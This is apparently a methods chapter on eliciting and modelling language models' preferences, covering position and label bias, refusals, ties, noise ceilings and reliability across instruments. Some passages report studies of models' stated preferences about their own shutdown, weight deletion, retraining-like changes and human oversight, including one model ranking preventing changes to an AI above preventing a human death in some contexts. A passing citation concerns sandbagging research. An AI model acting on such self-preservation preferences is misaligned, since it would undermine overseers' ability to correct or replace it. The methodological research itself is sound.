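Kumar and colleagues used a design of this kind to test whether a system's beliefs about its users change how much it favours helping them. They assembled 60 core tasks, 30 creative and 30 tedious, and presented each in several versions that differed only in who would benefit. Depending on the version, a user needed the result, a third party would use it, the system would do the task for its own interest, nobody would read the result, or the system could choose freely. The system had to do the task it chose, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. It could also opt out. Each copy of the system answered 2,272 comparisons, with every pair shown in both orders.

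The same task appeared with different beneficiaries in different pairs, so a preference for helping users could not be explained by a preference for the kind of task users bring. The two tasks within a pair were always different, because if only the beneficiary had changed, the system could easily have guessed what the researchers wanted to know.

The choice model needed a separate term for tedium because tedium has such a large effect. Without it, a beneficiary whose tasks happened to be paired with more tedious alternatives would have looked more attractive than it was. The estimate of tedium's effect is less reliable, because the creative tasks came from a collection written by people and the tedious ones came from templates. A preference for natural prose could therefore be mistaken for an aversion to tedium.

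The opt-out gives the utilities a zero point. Only the gaps between utilities matter in a Bradley–Terry model, so without a zero point the model can't distinguish a system that likes all the tasks from one that dislikes them all. Kumar and colleagues set the utility of opting out at zero, so the system would rather do a task with a positive utility than decline it. This let them report that every retrained copy valued every kind of task less than the original system did. However, retraining may instead have made opting out more attractive, which would produce the same figures.

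In the original system, tasks that helped the user had a utility 1.57 higher than tasks that helped a third party. Between two otherwise equal tasks, the system would choose the user's about 83% of the time. In the copies that had read about exploitative users, the gap was 0.15, which lowers that rate to 54%. Both faced the same tasks, so the tasks alone can't explain the difference. The pattern was less clear in the second system, OLMo.

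The design does not separate an aversion to tedium from imitation of people, who also tend to prefer creative work. Separating the two would require creative tasks that people dread, such as writing a eulogy, and repetitive tasks that they do for fun, such as word searches.

### The Moral Machine and its labels

A badly balanced set of items can make a model appear to have preferences it doesn't have. The Moral Machine experiment asked people whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail, and Takemoto later put similar scenarios to language models. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's study on LLaMa2-7B-chat with 50,000 scenarios and got nearly identical results. They then changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". With the new labels, the model almost always chose "(B)" or gave no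 valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

The reversal occurred because Takemoto's program had spread the attributes unevenly over the two options. When the choice was between people and pets, the option that spared the pets was Case 1 in 6,278 scenarios and Case 2 in 2,039. A system that always answered "Case 1" would have spared the pets 75% of the time, and one that always answered "(B)" would have spared them 25%. Either result would look like a moral view about animals. When the choice was between passengers and pedestrians, the option that spared the passengers was always Case 2, so attribute and position overlapped completely.

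Oh and Demberg generated new scenarios in which each attribute was equally likely to appear in either option. Two versions of the OLMo system chose "Case 2" more than 95% of the time, and their preferences on many attributes were now close to zero. LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 showed preferences on several attributes, but these often differed from those in the original study.

Balancing the scenarios removed the false preferences but not the sensitivity to labels. With the new scenarios, switching the labels from cases to letters changed 53% of the valid answers from LLaMa2-7B-chat and 20% of those from LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct. Across 16 versions of the prompt, the larger system answered only 12.6% of the scenarios the same way every time. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of wording, because the systems answered with some randomness and would have changed a few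 answers even if the prompt had stayed the same. All the systems date from 2024 or earlier.

Switching the labels and the scenarios separately can also distinguish a bias towards a label from a bias towards a position. In the study, Mistral-7B-Instruct changed 10% of its answers when only the labels switched places, but 78% when only the scenarios did. Oh and Demberg attribute this to a preference for one label. If a changed answer means that the system picked the other scenario, a preference for one position fits the results better. A system that always picked the same label would have changed its answer in both tests, whereas one that always picked whichever scenario came second would have changed it only when the scenarios switched.

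Many designs can't distinguish a preference for the label A from a preference for the first position because the first option is always A. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports this limitation in its own experiment. Varying the labels and the order independently solves the problem and produces four versions of each pair. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) similarly swapped the letters and kept the results for each assignment separate before pooling them.

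### Estimating the bias

Counterbalancing means presenting every pair in both orders equally often. It doesn't stop a system from favouring a position, but it allows the researcher to measure how much it does so. In the choice model from the previous section, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the poem over the spreadsheet is

b(x_poem − x_spreadsheet) + c when the poem comes first, and

b(x_poem − x_spreadsheet) − c when it comes second.

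Half the sum of the log odds from the two orders is the effect of the tasks, and half their difference is the position bias. Suppose the system chooses the poem 90% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The log odds are 2.2 and 0, so the tasks and the position each contribute 1.1. Without the bias, the system would choose the poem 75% of the time, but a researcher who always listed the poem first would have reported 90%.

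Researchers need to estimate position bias separately for each instrument. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, Mistral Large favoured the second option by about 4 to 1 when choosing between questions, and the first by about 60 to 1 when choosing between job assignments. Biases were smaller on average in systems that reason before answering. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, found that telling a system the options are in random order does not remove the bias. It concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy when researchers can see only a system's text.

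Averaging over both option orders without reporting position bias can make that bias look like indifference. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine systems 18 dilemmas and collected 40 answers to each, half in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" every time in both orders, so its average for either side was exactly 50%, the same as for a system that saw equal merit in both. On the same dilemma, Claude Fable 5 favoured the same side 93% of the time, changing its letter when the options swapped places.

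Won and colleagues recommend reporting how often the letter a system picks most often stays the same when the options are swapped. This figure should also be compared with chance, because an indifferent system would have the same majority letter in both orders on about a third of the dilemmas. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on all 18, which is clearly a bias. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on nine, a result Won and colleagues treat as undetermined.

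A single bias estimate for each system can also hide order effects. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) points out that pooled scores combine how often answers change when the options are reordered with which position those answers favor. If a system always takes the first option on half the pairs and the second on the other half, its overall c is about zero, even though the order determines every answer. Researchers therefore need to check the results for each pair before using one c for all of them.

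### Asking the system or making it do the task

Making a system do what it chooses gives the choice a consequence, but it costs more, and many outcomes are impossible to deliver. A researcher can ask whether a system would prefer a fall in global poverty but can't cause one in response to the answer. The cost is manageable for tasks. Wang and colleagues spent about $800 on all their tests of 20 systems, partly because they cut the job assignments short. Checking that the system did the task it named is also worthwhile, because a system that chooses a spreadsheet task and then writes a poem has given conflicting evidence.

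### Sampled answers or probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If its reply must start with A or B, a researcher can read the probabilities of the two letters directly. Estimating them from sampled answers takes many calls to the model, and even with 40 answers, the estimate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points if the true split is even.

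Buchanan and Foster (2026) argue for direct readings in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. When the choice is a single token, the gap between the system's raw scores for the permitted answers determines how it ranks them. That gap plays the same role as b(x_A − x_B) + c in the choice model, so the researcher can fit the predictors to it without first estimating a probability from counts. Kumar and colleagues also read the first-token probabilities, although their prompt told the system to complete the task. They checked that the probabilities of A and B summed to 1.000. If the sum were 0.6, rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1 would discard other responses the system was likely to give, including refusals.

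Many commercial systems do not reveal these probabilities, and a first-token reading does not capture choices a system makes after reasoning. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) therefore uses separate prompts for reasoning off and reasoning on. The system replies with a single letter when reasoning is off. When reasoning is on, it thinks in free text and ends with a line such as "Answer: A", so the researcher has to sample complete replies.

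The test setting can change the result considerably. Won and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 kept the same letter on 61% of dilemmas when accessed through a subscription program, 39% through the developer's programming interface, and 22% through that interface with reasoning on. A study meant to predict choices in ordinary use should test the system under those conditions, even if direct readings would be cheaper.

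### Free text or a fixed format

Free text lets a system decline, set conditions or suggest a compromise the researcher hadn't thought of, but someone then has to classify the replies. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had another language model sort them into four types, which adds a second source of error. Fixed-format answers are easier to count, but the format can force a choice where there is no preference. A practical way to combine the two is to require a letter on the first line and leave the rest of the reply free, as Wang and colleagues did.

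Researchers should save the complete replies, whatever the format. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), the program that extracted GPT-5's ratings had a fault and recorded a rating for only 15.6% of 67,340 calls. The researchers had already based hypotheses for a follow-up study on the faulty figures. They could correct the data only because they had kept every reply.

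### All pairs or selected pairs

Fifty items make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. Presenting each pair in both orders takes 2,450 calls, and running everything five times takes 12,250 calls for one system, one persona and one wording. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items, so 60 tasks in five versions each, or 300 items, would make 44,850 pairs.

Testing all pairs is worthwhile for finding out whether preferences form loops, because a researcher can detect a loop only by comparing all three of its options with each other. A fraction of the pairs is enough to estimate utilities. A random 300 of the 1,225 pairs would include each item 12 times on average. To compare accounts, researchers should mostly test pairs on which the accounts disagree, and include some random pairs to measure how well the accounts predict choices in general.

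The selected pairs must link all the items, directly or through others, to place them on one scale. Wang and colleagues numbered the questions in each of their ten categories from 1 to 20 and compared only questions with the same number. This reduced the number of pairs from 19,900 to 900, but split the 200 questions into 20 groups with no comparisons between them. Adding 5 to every utility in one group would not change any prediction about the tested pairs. Their fitting method sets the groups' relative positions by pulling all utilities towards zero, so those positions are assumed rather than measured. Category averages are safer than comparisons between individual questions in different groups, because each group had one question from every category. A few dozen pairs linking the groups would have put all the questions on one scale.

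### Refusals, ties and malformed answers

Some replies pick neither option, and researchers often discard them. Suppose a system faces 100 pairs, each with an interesting but risky task and a safe but dull one. It picks the risky task 20 times, picks the safe one 20 times and refuses to choose 60 times. If the refusals are discarded, the choices are evenly split and risk seems not to matter, even though the system agreed to do the risky task in only 20 of 100 cases. Discarding the refusals therefore removes most of the evidence for the account based on harmlessness training.

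Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, found a similar loss in tests for social bias. When they asked what action to take in matters such as housing assistance, Llama 3.1 8B refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. Standard filters remove these replies before scoring. Putting them back did not help, because most scoring methods rated a polite refusal as unbiased, which made the group refused more often look better treated. Kashif and colleagues recommend keeping refusal as a separate outcome. Refusals must also be counted carefully, since a filter that missed the curly apostrophe in "can't" overlooked 20 of them and lowered the ratio of refusals between the two groups from 1.76 to 1.15.

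Suppressing refusals can change the choices too. Oh and Demberg added an instruction never to start a reply with "I", since many refusals begin "I cannot choose". The instruction changed 87% of LLaMa2-7B-chat's valid answers. Refusals can also depend on settings. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly all of 480 calls about two veterinary dilemmas with reasoning off, but none with a fixed reasoning budget. The record of each call should therefore include its date and settings.

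Ties raise a similar problem. Mahajan and colleagues let 24 systems answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing values in the abstract, and between 48% and 100% of each system's answers were neutral. They excluded these answers from the rankings, so each system's ranking was based on a different set of pairs. An alternative is a choice model that includes ties as a third outcome, such as Roger Davidson's. Options with utilities u_A and u_B have weights e^u_A and e^u_B, as in Bradley–Terry, and a tie has the weight ν·e^((u_A + u_B)/2), where ν measures how readily the system declares ties. With utilities of 2 and 1 and ν = 1, the probabilities are about 51% for A, 19% for B and 31% for a tie. The model predicts most ties where the utilities are close, so frequent ties between a very useful task and a useless one would suggest a habit of staying neutral. "Depends" should not count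 as a tie, because a system may have a strong preference once it knows more.

Malformed answers are rarely spread evenly. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found significantly more of them in base models than in systems trained to follow instructions. Discarding them would distort the comparison that could show what later training adds. A few missing answers can also lead to larger losses. In *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), a LLaMA system refused only 37 of 1,500 questionnaire items (2.5%), but five of the 15 questionnaires were lost because each had to be nearly complete.

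The following scheme keeps the different replies apart.

| Reply | What to record | Use in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Names a task and does it | The choice, the order and the labels | Ordinary choice |
| Names one task and does the other | Both tasks | Separate category, checked by hand |
| Declines | Which task it objects to, if it says | Separate outcome |
| Calls the options equal | A tie | Third outcome in the choice model |
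| Says that it depends | The missing condition | New question with the condition supplied |
| Can't be read | The full reply | Repeat under a fixed rule, and report the number |

If the choice model can't represent refusals, a researcher can fit the accounts twice, first counting every refusal as a choice of the safer task and then as a choice of the riskier one. If the same account predicts better both times, its lead doesn't come from how the researcher handled the refusals. If a different account predicts better each time, the choices collected so far can't show which account is the better predictor.

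## Checking that the preferences are stable enough

Unstable choices cause a similar problem. Suppose one account predicts that the system will choose the poem over the spreadsheet 80% of the time, and another predicts 60%. If rewording the question moves the actual rate from 55% to 85%, which account looks better depends on the wording. Researchers can check for this instability before fitting any models. A sensible order is to repeat the same prompt, swap the options, reword the question, change the response format, look for preference loops, and then try another way of measuring preferences.

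### Repeating the question and swapping the options

Repeating a prompt shows how much a choice depends on chance. If the system chooses a poem over the other option in 52 of 100 runs, it has no clear preference under that prompt. This result counts against any account that predicted a clear preference, but it doesn't help rank accounts that all predicted a near-even split.

Repeating a question is informative only if the system samples its answers. Many researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero, so the system always writes its most probable token. Mahajan and colleagues used such deterministic output and treated stable rankings across identical runs as a sign of genuine propensities. But at temperature zero, a system that leans 51% towards A answers A every time, just like one that leans 99%. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*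 (2026), a study of taste in films, presented the same comparisons ten times at temperature zero and required an average consistency of at least 95%. Passing that test doesn't show a strong preference, though failing it would point to a technical fault or a near tie.

Repeating questions on a single afternoon also misses slower changes. For *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, sacrificing one person to save several, and it answered "Yes" 30% of the time. Nine days later, the same prompt and version of the system produced "Yes" in 14 of 100 trials, a drop too large to be explained by chance. Himmelreich suspects that the safety filters around the system had changed. If a researcher had fitted the accounts to the first set of answers and tested them on the second, every account's predictions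 would have been off for a reason unrelated to its merits. Spreading the trials for each pair and wording over the whole collection period keeps such drift from being mistaken for a preference.

Swapping the order of the options reveals position bias, and a constant in the choice model can correct for it if it is moderate. If order alone decides a pair, the pair can test only the account based on format. Order alone decided DeepSeek-V4-Flash's choices on all 18 dilemmas posed by Won and colleagues. With reasoning enabled, the same system chose the same letter in both orders on only 22% of them, so a system that fails the swap test may still be usable with different settings.

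Split-half reliability summarizes this check over a whole set of items. The researcher scores every item once from each order and correlates the two sets of scores. Each half contains only half the data, so the Spearman–Brown formula converts the correlation r into an estimate for the full set, 2r/(1 + r). A correlation of 0.6, for example, becomes a reliability of 0.75. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) included a system in its main comparison only if, among other requirements, the median reliability reached 0.5. A measure that passes one check can still fail another, so a study needs to run the others too. For one of the paper's measures of how OLMo-3 7B Instruct responds to a user's opinion, two wordings of the opinion gave nearly the same results, with a correlation of 0.92, but the reliability across answer orders was −0.01.

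### Changing the wording and the response format

Himmelreich also reworded the trolley question. The original prompt only named the problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o answered "Yes" 14% of the time, and 69% of its replies were refusals or gave no clear answer. It answered "Yes" 100% of the time when the prompt described the scenario, and 99% when the prompt asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. Himmelreich concludes that safety refusals were hiding a willingness to sacrifice one person for several. But the clear answers to the original prompt were almost evenly split, 14 "Yes" to 17 "No", so refusals can't be the whole explanation.

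Rewording a question may also change its meaning. GPT-4o-mini almost never advised pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley (7%) but usually called it permissible (92%). These answers don't necessarily contradict each other, because someone can consider an act permissible without advising it. To allow for such differences, the film study used three wordings for much the same evaluation and a fourth, about fit with an audience, that should change the answers. A system that gave the same ranking under all four might not have been responding to the question.

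Reversing the question is a stricter test, because we know in advance that the answer should reverse too. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked systems whether using a tool would be wise in a given situation, and then whether it would be unwise, a mistake or something to avoid. Some systems said "No" to most questions, answering "Yes" only 15–20% of the time when asked whether using the tool was wise, and mostly 9–26% of the time under the reversed wordings. If we take their answers at face value, these systems opposed using the tool under the first wording and favoured it under the others.

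If a new wording shifts the results for every pair by about the same amount, one extra term in the choice model can correct for it. If it reorders the options, pooling the wordings would mix different rankings, and an account that performs best under one wording explains only the answers to that wording.

Changing the response format often changes the size of a preference but not its direction. In one test, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs of twelve tasks, first in free text and then in a structured format that forced a choice. One of the tasks was to do nothing, and its utility was fixed at zero. Every task stayed on the same side of zero in both formats, but the utilities changed, in some cases by more than their uncertainty. Part of the reason is that both systems often refused to choose between two harmful tasks when they could reply freely. After a result like this,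 we can still say that a system would rather write a poem than do nothing, but not by how much. Accounts need the size of the preference to predict choice probabilities.

Small changes to a format can matter more than a complete rephrasing. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* also ranked systems by how strongly their answers responded to the costs and benefits of using the tool. The ranking barely changed under five rephrasings, or when lettered options listed "Yes" first (correlations of 0.87–0.94), but the correlation fell to 0.58 when "No" came first.

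### Loops among three options

Some loops arise by chance, especially when the system is nearly indifferent between options, so researchers have to compare the number of loops with the number a single noisy ranking would produce. Chawla and colleagues used strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a system that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. They measured the system's average shortfall from this condition and compared it with the shortfall in choices simulated from a single noisy ranking.

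The study's seven systems compared every pair of 50 items in each of four sets. In nearly all cases, the shortfall was larger than noise could explain. It persisted when the wording and order were held fixed, so changes in wording or order can't have caused all of it.

The condition assumes that every option is equally noisy. The Thurstonian model used by Mazeika and colleagues gives each outcome its own spread, so it can violate the condition, though it too cannot produce a true loop. For example, an option that a system values highly but erratically might beat a mediocre option 63% of the time and a poor one 75% of the time, even though the mediocre option almost always beats the poor one.

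Chawla and colleagues suggest that the loops arise because a system combines several value systems absorbed from different authors and raters. But two of their four sets of comparisons were factual (which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life), and they needed the equivalent of more than four rankings to describe Qwen 2.5 14B's answers about half-lives. Conflicting values can hardly explain that, so some of the loops in the moral comparisons may also have another cause, such as uncertainty about how to compare the items.

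Researchers can still compare the accounts when preferences form loops, but the loops limit how well any account can predict choices. A choice model of the form b(x_A − x_B) + c gives each option one number, so it can't reproduce a loop whatever the source of x. To measure how much this limits prediction, a researcher can compare the best single set of utilities with a model that has a separate probability for every pair, testing both on repeats that neither was fitted to. If the second model predicts much better, even the best account will leave much of the behaviour unexplained.

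### The noise ceiling

No account can predict chance. If a system picks the poem over the spreadsheet 80% of the time, the best strategy is to guess the poem every time, which gives an accuracy of 80%. Log loss has a similar limit. An account that gives the poem a probability of q has an expected loss of

−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

The expected log loss is lowest, at 0.500, when q is 0.8. An overconfident account that gives the poem 95% has a loss of 0.640, and one that predicts an even split has a loss of 0.693. The noise ceiling for this pair is therefore an accuracy of 80% and a log loss of 0.500 (for log loss it is strictly a floor, since lower is better). Any account that improves on an even split must score between 0.693 and 0.500, so even a large difference in merit between accounts will look small. The ceiling for a whole test is the average over its choices.

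Researchers have to estimate the ceiling on prediction accuracy from repeated answers, and with only a few repeats the estimate tends to be too high. If an indifferent system answers five times, its more frequent answer will account for 69% of the replies on average, although nobody could expect to predict more than 50%. A safer method is to take the majority answer from half of the repeats and check how often it matches the other half. This slightly underestimates the ceiling, because the majority answer in the first half is sometimes not the one the system is more likely to give.

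A more serious flaw of repeating a single wording is that it can overstate the ceiling. Suppose the system picks the poem 90% of the time under one wording and 30% of the time under another. Repeating only the first wording suggests a ceiling of 90% accuracy and a log loss of 0.325. But an account based on the tasks alone has to make the same prediction for both wordings. If the test uses them equally often, the system picks the poem 60% of the time overall, so the ceiling for such an account is 60% accuracy and a log loss of 0.673. At temperature zero, repeating a wording always produces the same answer, so repeats suggest a ceiling of 100% even if different wordings produce opposite answers.

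An account that uses the wording as a predictor could reach 80% in this example, because it could switch its prediction for the second wording. The right ceiling therefore depends on what information the accounts may use. If the claim is about what a system prefers regardless of how the question is asked, the repeats have to cover the wordings and instruments the claim applies to.

### One set of outcomes, five instruments

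Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, measured how much the instrument matters while keeping the outcomes and systems the same. The 15 outcomes concerned the systems themselves and included shutdown, loss of memory between conversations, repetitive work and human oversight. Hung tested eight systems on each outcome with five instruments, five times each, producing 11,400 scored elicitations.

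One instrument was a forced choice between two outcomes. In another, the system had to predict its own choice. Two were "ramps", in which the system played a game for points and the highest-scoring option also brought about an outcome that became more severe as the game went on. One ramp gave the severity in numbers and the other in words, and each was scored by the severity at which the system stopped choosing that option. In the last instrument, the system had to state an exchange rate between outcomes directly. Because the instruments used different units, Hung standardized the scores for each system and instrument.

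Hung then used generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing that divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources. These are the results for the five systems with complete data.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes that all systems rate high or low under every instrument | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Differences between systems that persist across instruments | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
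| Effects of the instrument that all systems share | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Differences between systems that change with the instrument | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Variation between repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

The second and fourth rows together make up the system-specific signal, which is what distinguishes one system's ranking from another's. The part that changes with the instrument is 0.1963/(0.1963 + 0.0279), or 87.6%, of that signal. Differences in the instruments' precision could produce some of this share, so Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each system had one fixed set of preferences that drove all five instruments. In the simulations, the share averaged 27.8%, with a 95th percentile of 36.5% and a maximum of 44.2%, about half the real result.

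The same variances give the generalizability coefficient, which estimates how well the differences between systems would carry over to a new set of instruments. Averaging over five instruments divides the instrument-dependent part by 5, and averaging over 25 answers divides the variation between repeats by 25:

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

With one instrument and one repeat, nothing averages out:

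0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279) = 0.051

Asking the same question more often helps little. Even unlimited repeats with one instrument would remove only the last term, which would raise the coefficient to 0.124. Hung estimates that reaching 0.80, a conventional standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments with five repeats each.

Instruments agreed when their tasks were similar. Across the 15 outcomes, forced choices correlated at 0.99 with the systems' predictions of those choices, and the numerical ramp correlated at 0.86 with the verbal one. But forced choices correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical ramp and at −0.29 with the verbal one. Checking a forced-choice ranking by asking systems to predict their choices therefore shows very little about whether other instruments would produce the same ranking.

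Stability also varied widely between outcomes, which the overall coefficient does not show. Human oversight had the highest coefficient (0.894), followed by criticism (0.769) and the properties of a successor system (0.746). The coefficient was zero for weight deletion, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation and memory between conversations. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only five systems, and the highest of the 15 is probably partly due to chance. The high coefficient for oversight means that some systems consistently accept it more readily than others do, not that systems in general want it.

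### Limits of the result

Hung's paper is a single-author preprint from a research sprint, and missing answers narrowed its scope. Claude Opus 4.8 gave usable answers in 63.3% of its calls and refused in 18.4%. Hermes 3, built on Llama 3.1 70B, gave usable answers in only 37.1%, often because it ran out of space. The main analysis excluded both, along with Llama 3.1 70B itself. The question format also affected the response rate. Asking for an exchange rate produced 71.9% usable answers and 8.6% refusals, while the verbal ramp produced 92.3% usable answers.

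Some usable answers contained little information. On the exchange-rate instrument, 96% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro were exactly zero, and Hung kept this system in the analysis. Standardizing such scores magnifies the few that differ, which may exaggerate the disagreement between instruments. The verbal ramp may also have an orientation error, since both negative correlations between instruments involve it and Hung had to write its wording for favourable outcomes. Neither problem seems to explain the main result. The instrument-dependent share stayed between 81.3% and 93.4% when Hung removed any one instrument, and between 78.4% and 92.5% without any one system.

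Each instrument had a single wording, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from that of the words. Hung did not build the planned behavioural instrument, so the study also did not test choices whose consequences the system would face. A system's preferences over tasks it then has to do might carry over better than its answers about deletion.

The coefficient counts only differences between systems as signal. If every system preferred engaging work to shutdown under every instrument, that preference would be perfectly stable but would add nothing to the numerator. For explaining one system's ranking without comparing it with others, the shared part is signal too. The stable variance is then 0.1883 + 0.0279 = 0.2162, and the instrument-dependent variance is 0.3124 + 0.1963 = 0.5087. This gives a coefficient of 0.21 for one instrument and one repeat, and 0.65 for the full design.

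So shared preferences can be much more stable than one would conclude from 0.051 or 0.348, though they are far from fixed. The near-zero correlations between families come from rankings averaged over all eight systems, so even the average ranking depended heavily on the format. Because some instruments are near-duplicates, 0.65 is probably too high an estimate for an unfamiliar instrument.

### What low reliability hides

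Unreliable measurements weaken every correlation with them. Psychologists describe the effect with the attenuation formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If an account's predictor has no measurement error, its correlation with the measured preferences can be at most the square root of their reliability. That limit is about 0.23 for a reliability of 0.051 and about 0.59 for a reliability of 0.348. An account that perfectly explained the stable differences between systems would therefore correlate at only about 0.23 with the answers to one instrument asked once, and someone who didn't know the limit would probably reject the account.

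Low reliability also makes competing accounts harder to tell apart. Suppose one account has a true correlation of 0.9 with the stable preferences and another has 0.6. With a reliability of 0.051, the observed correlations would be about 0.20 and 0.14. With a reliability of 0.348, they would be about 0.53 and 0.35, a much larger difference. An account that predicts the effects of the instrument can exceed these caps, because it explains some of the variation that counts as error for the other accounts.

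Hung's comparison of Hermes and Llama shows how noisy answers can mislead. The two systems share a base model and differ only in later training. The correlation of just 0.05 between their preferences would strongly support the training account if Hermes's answers were reliable, but more than half of them were unusable. Hermes's ranking also correlated at 0.26 or less with every other system's. Hung accepts that we can't tell from the data whether later training changed the preferences or noise hid a similarity.

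### Why studies of coherence disagree

Mazeika and colleagues based their claim of coherent utilities on evidence that preferences rarely formed loops and that choices between held-out pairs could be predicted accurately. Several later studies reached less favourable conclusions, mostly by varying something the original work had kept fixed or by setting a stricter standard.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, introduced the numerical ramp that Hung later used. They told eight systems to maximize their points in a game, then attached consequences such as deletion, shutdown or free time to one of the options. The consequence had 11 levels of intensity, with 50 answers at each. Of the 48 combinations of system and consequence, only five (10.4%) met their criteria for coherence, and 26 (54.2%) showed no trade-off. (The text gives 8.3% and seven systems in one place,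 but the tables support the higher figures.)

A system can have stable preferences without making trade-offs. Claude Opus 4.1 didn't vary its choices for four of the six consequences, which is how a system would behave if it cared only about the points, or about following the instruction to maximize them. The criteria also required choices to change steadily, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's result counted as weak even though its choices went from one extreme to the other as restrictions on its capabilities became more severe. The 10.4% therefore includes only the combinations with orderly trade-offs, and many of the others could still be predictable.

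*Incoherent Values?* tested whether making an outcome better makes a system more likely to choose it. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes. The win rate should never fall as the outcome improves. This held for an average of 59.5% of outcomes, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1% across 16 configurations. More capable systems did not reliably score higher. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3%.

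Under this standard, a single small dip fails a curve, but a system that ignores the improvements and always gives the same answer passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and its average curve was notably flat. The GLM-4.5 base model had the lowest. The researchers read its choices directly from its probabilities, which are rarely exactly equal, so even the slightest dip counts as a failure. This may explain much of its low score. Its choices still showed a significant trend in 87.4% of cases.

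The same study also found that choices can be highly predictable even when they fail a strict test of order. When systems chose between two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. A model given only the version and the competing outcome distinguished held-out wins from losses with an AUC (the probability that it ranks a random win above a random loss) of 91.8%. With the version labels shuffled, the AUC was 66.4%.

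Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the job the system was doing when it chose. Five systems compared countries and outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no job specified. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the job significantly altered its preferences between countries in 37% of comparisons. Paraphrasing did so in 10%. Changing the temperature did so in 5%, about what chance would produce at their significance threshold.

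Rankings of 50 outcomes remained similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between jobs. The correlation is high mostly because the rankings agreed on easy comparisons, such as nuclear war being worse than losing a little money. Closer comparisons changed more. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions tested. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts. Exchange rates between outcomes were even less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. That ratio is inflated because it compares the extremes of five noisy estimates. The typical ratio between two contexts was 1.55.

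Changing the task may also change the question the system is answering. A system that picks a country for a Reddit post may be judging what Reddit users would like. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the preferences changed or only the system's idea of what the user expected. Accounts based on imitation or pleasing the user would predict such shifts, while an account based on a fixed ranking would not.

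*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* set a stricter standard than any of these tests, because it required dollar amounts from different types of question to agree. All six systems failed overall. The average error was 1.6–6.1% of the price for flights and apartments and 18.9–44.9% for hotels. But answers to the two types of question clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2.1–12.5% of comparisons. The systems were judging another person's wishes, so these results are only indirect evidence about the systems' own preferences.

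GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 also chose between sequences of two tasks. The utility of a sequence rose with the sum of its tasks' utilities, though not exactly. Haiku preferred many single tasks to doing nothing, but preferred doing nothing to sequences of those tasks. An aversion to longer work would explain this without contradiction, so an account that only adds utilities could fail here even if the preferences were stable.

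These findings are largely compatible. A system can have few loops under one wording and keep the same broad ranking in every context, yet still give exchange rates that are useless outside the prompt that produced them. Few loops and a consistent ranking are enough for an account of broad rankings, but an account that predicts exact trade-offs also needs stable exchange rates.

### How far apart the predictions must be

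Collecting more choices under one wording reduces random error but not the bias from the wording itself, so a large sample can strongly support the wrong account. Using more wordings and instruments helps if their effects differ enough to average out.

A researcher can therefore first measure how much the AI's choices vary with wording and instrument, using a separate set of choices from those that will score the accounts. Suppose the AI chooses the poem over the spreadsheet between 60% and 85% of the time across the planned wordings and instruments. Accounts that predict 80% and 60% are 20 percentage points apart, but the rate varies by 25 points, so this pair of options can't show which account predicts better. If the AI chooses the limerick over the invoices between 65% and 80% of the time, the rate varies by only 15 points. Accounts that predict 80% and 20% for that pair are 60 points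 apart, so it belongs in the test. The researcher has to fix the list of wordings and instruments in advance, because adding more tends to widen the range.

The test should compare accounts only where their predictions differ by more than the system's answers shift when the wording or the instrument changes. Only changes that should make no difference count towards this shift. For example, if the persona account predicts that a system playing an accountant will switch to the spreadsheet, the switch is evidence for that account rather than instability.

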